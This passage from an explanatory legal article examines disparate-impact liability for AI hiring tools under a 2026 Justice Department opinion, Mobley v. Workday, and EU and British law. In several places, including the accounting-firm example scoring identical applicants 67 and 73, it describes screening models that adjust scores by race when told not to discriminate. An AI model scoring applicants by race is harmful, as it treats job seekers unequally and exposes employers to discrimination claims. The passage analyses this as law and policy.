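The Justice Department applied its argument to federal employment law on June 9. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sent the EEOC an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If employers are liable for those effects regardless of intent, the office argues, they will make decisions by race to protect themselves, and the government will have indirectly caused discrimination.

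The office's main example is New Haven's decision to throw out its firefighters' exam results. The city responded to the pressure as the office describes, but it lost in the Supreme Court, so employers already had a strong legal reason not to do the same.

The office keeps the ban on disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and doesn't conclude that the ban is unconstitutional. It models this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 case in which the Supreme Court gave a similarly narrow reading to part of the Voting Rights Act.

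An invented example shows how much harder this makes a claim. Suppose a delivery company tells a model to shortlist only drivers who live within five miles of its depot. A hundred Black and a hundred white drivers apply, and 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white applicants live close enough. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.60. If the company instead asked whether applicants could reliably reach the depot by 6 a.m., 54 Black applicants and 60 white applicants would pass, for a ratio of 0.90.

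A Black applicant who lives eight miles away and owns a car would face three obstacles under the office's reading.

First, courts would presume the five-mile rule to be job-related. The company would need only a reasonable purpose, such as reducing lateness, and wouldn't have to show that nearby drivers were more punctual. The office's examples of presumptively job-related requirements include high-school graduation, which the employer in *Griggs* had failed to justify. The office stresses that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, but the trial court had found no such discrimination.

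The applicant would also have to prove that the five-mile rule caused the gap. That is simple if the model only measures distance, but much harder if it reads whole applications and produces one score, because nobody may be able to isolate the part that disadvantaged him. Title VII helps somewhat, since a court can treat a process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated.

Finally, he would have to prove that asking about travel works equally well, taking cost into account. Showing that its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable would not be enough. The company could point out that an address is easier to check than a promise to arrive on time.

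The EEOC's 1978 guidelines place a much heavier burden on the employer. An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact is generally expected to conduct a study showing that the process is valid for the job. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items marked as essential in the guidelines' documentation requirements for one type of study. The Office considers this burden unlawful and argues that it pushes employers towards racial balancing. A small firm might well find it easier to equalise its results than to produce such a study. But the burden could be reduced without presuming that almost any requirement is job-related.

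In the opinion, the office also answers a question that *Ames* left open. It takes the view that white applicants and men can bring disparate impact claims on the same terms as anyone else, and that an employer can't defend a practice by arguing that it makes the workforce more diverse. White applicants who brought such a claim against an anti-bias instruction would face the same three obstacles.

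The office allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and a correspondence test fits its approach better than a comparison of selection rates. If a model gives otherwise identical files different scores because of race, a neutral requirement can't explain the disparity.

### What the opinion and the order leave in place

The Justice Department presented the opinion as a way to implement Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", rejects disparate impact liability where it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination from unequal outcomes. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the order told agencies to give disparate impact claims a lower priority. The order mainly affects which cases the government pursues, while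 the opinion concerns what an employer has to prove.

Neither document can repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain. An employer could follow the opinion and still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant if the judge reads Title VII differently.

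That may be why former agency leaders, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), called the opinion a risk to employers. A company that stops checking its model because the EEOC has lost interest will have little evidence to defend the model in a private suit. The opinion also doesn't affect age claims, because classifications by age are less suspect under the Constitution than those by race.

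### Changing the rule for everyone

States and civil-rights lawyers reply that an employer can narrow a gap without sorting anyone by race. In February 2025, a group of state attorneys general led by Massachusetts and Illinois published guidance recommending measures that apply to all candidates, such as wide recruitment and standardised hiring criteria. On this view, the law requires the delivery company to drop an unnecessary barrier. The company can ask every driver about travel and decide without knowing any driver's race. The Supreme Court also encouraged race-neutral remedies in the 2015 housing case from which the Office of Legal Counsel takes many of its limits.

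The office argues in response that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because members of some group then lose out. Suppose a white applicant lives two miles from the depot but has no reliable way to get there by 6 a.m. He would have passed the old rule but fails the new one. If the company switched rules to reduce a racial gap, he could argue that he lost the job because of race.

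This position is contested. The opinion supports it with a passage from *Callais* about government decisions and with Justice Alito's dissent when the Court declined to hear the Virginia school case. But the position is hard to reconcile with the office's own third requirement, under which a claimant can win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. If adopting the alternative to reduce disparate impact is also discrimination, the employer could be liable whether it adopts the alternative or refuses it. The employer might escape liability by pointing to another motive, such as finding more capable drivers, but two companies with identical rules would then have different legal positions because their managers had different motives.

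The reply has limits, because a law that required equal selection rates could produce bad neutral rules, like the blind hiring formula that rewarded long hair. The travel question avoids this problem because reaching the depot is part of the job. A law against unequal outcomes is therefore less likely to demand unequal treatment if it requires employers to justify their criteria and consider better ones, but not to achieve equal rates.

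Language models also make neutral changes easier in some ways. A company can redact the files, write precise criteria into the prompt or choose another model, and each change applies to everyone. These changes are safer than adding "Do not discriminate", which may lead the model to adjust individual scores by race.

### Mobley v. Workday

Individuals can sue over unequal outcomes even if the federal government doesn't. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was hired for none of them.

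In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the traditional task of screening out candidates to its software. Developers may therefore have to answer for a model's results even when another company makes the hire.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. The ruling was preliminary, and she did not find that the software discriminates.

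The June opinion gives Workday little help with this claim because it binds only the EEOC and doesn't address age. The age statute itself may protect Workday better, since two federal appeals courts outside California have held that it doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims.

### The European Union and Britain

European law draws the same distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a justified way to pursue a legitimate aim. EU directives require the rule to be "appropriate and necessary", and Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires it to be "proportionate". Both tests are stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's, so the delivery company would have to explain why it couldn't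 ask about travel instead of using distance.

British law is also stricter about well-meant unequal treatment. A council let people swim free once they reached pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay 75 pence while she got in free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords ruled in 1990 that this was direct discrimination because James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

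This could make an overcorrecting model a bigger legal risk for a British employer than for an American one. Under the accounting firm's neutral instruction, the model gave a white applicant 67 points and an otherwise identical Black applicant 73. In the United States, the white applicant would struggle to prove that the firm intended to discriminate. In Britain, he would have to show that he scored lower because of his race, but not that anyone intended it, and the firm generally couldn't justify direct racial discrimination. The legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in 2022 that lawyers had been too quick to treat biased algorithms only as indirect discrimination.

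Both systems allow some positive action for disadvantaged groups. A British employer can offer training to people from an underrepresented group or encourage them to apply. It can also prefer a candidate from such a group over an equally qualified rival, if this is proportionate and the employer has no general policy of favouring the group. In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women. Two years later, it accepted a similar scheme that left room to choose a man after an individual assessment.

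An instruction to give every Black applicant six extra points would fail these tests. Even an instruction to break ties in favour of women would need care, because someone must first decide that two candidates are equally qualified. In 2019, an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police after the force treated 127 candidates as equal because they had all passed an interview, then gave priority to those with certain protected attributes. A model that scores candidates as "suitable" or "unsuitable" would risk the same mistake.

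### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer that wants to know whether its model treats groups equally may need data on people's race or religion, which European privacy law restricts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit and university admissions. They may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also limit access, not pass the data to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

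The exception matters less for sex and age, which aren't in the EU's special category of sensitive data. It also doesn't allow a bank to use applicants' race to decide on loans. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the businesses that use them, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". It also proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, which the original act scheduled for August 2026.

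British data law more explicitly separates testing for bias from making decisions about people. An organisation may process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, but that permission doesn't cover decisions about a particular person. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

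The rules differ most in whether they require a developer to look for bias, and in what it may do afterwards.

| Rules | What a developer may know | Testing for bias | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced before it took effect) | Group data, within privacy law | Expected as part of reasonable care | Had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful treatment or impact |
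| Colorado's 2027 law | Group data, within privacy law; must disclose known risks | Allowed but not specifically required | Free to make lawful changes; must report important ones to businesses |
| Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Group statistics | Allowed but not required | May stop unequal treatment; suspect if the aim is to alter racial balance |
| EU law | Race, if strictly necessary to address bias in a high-risk system | Required for high-risk systems once those duties apply | Must address bias, without automatic preferences |
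| British law | Race, to monitor equality between groups | Public bodies have to consider it | May adopt fairer neutral criteria; preferences only in narrow cases |

A correspondence test avoids many of these restrictions because the developer can invent the applicants. It needs no real person's sensitive data, and nobody gains or loses a loan.
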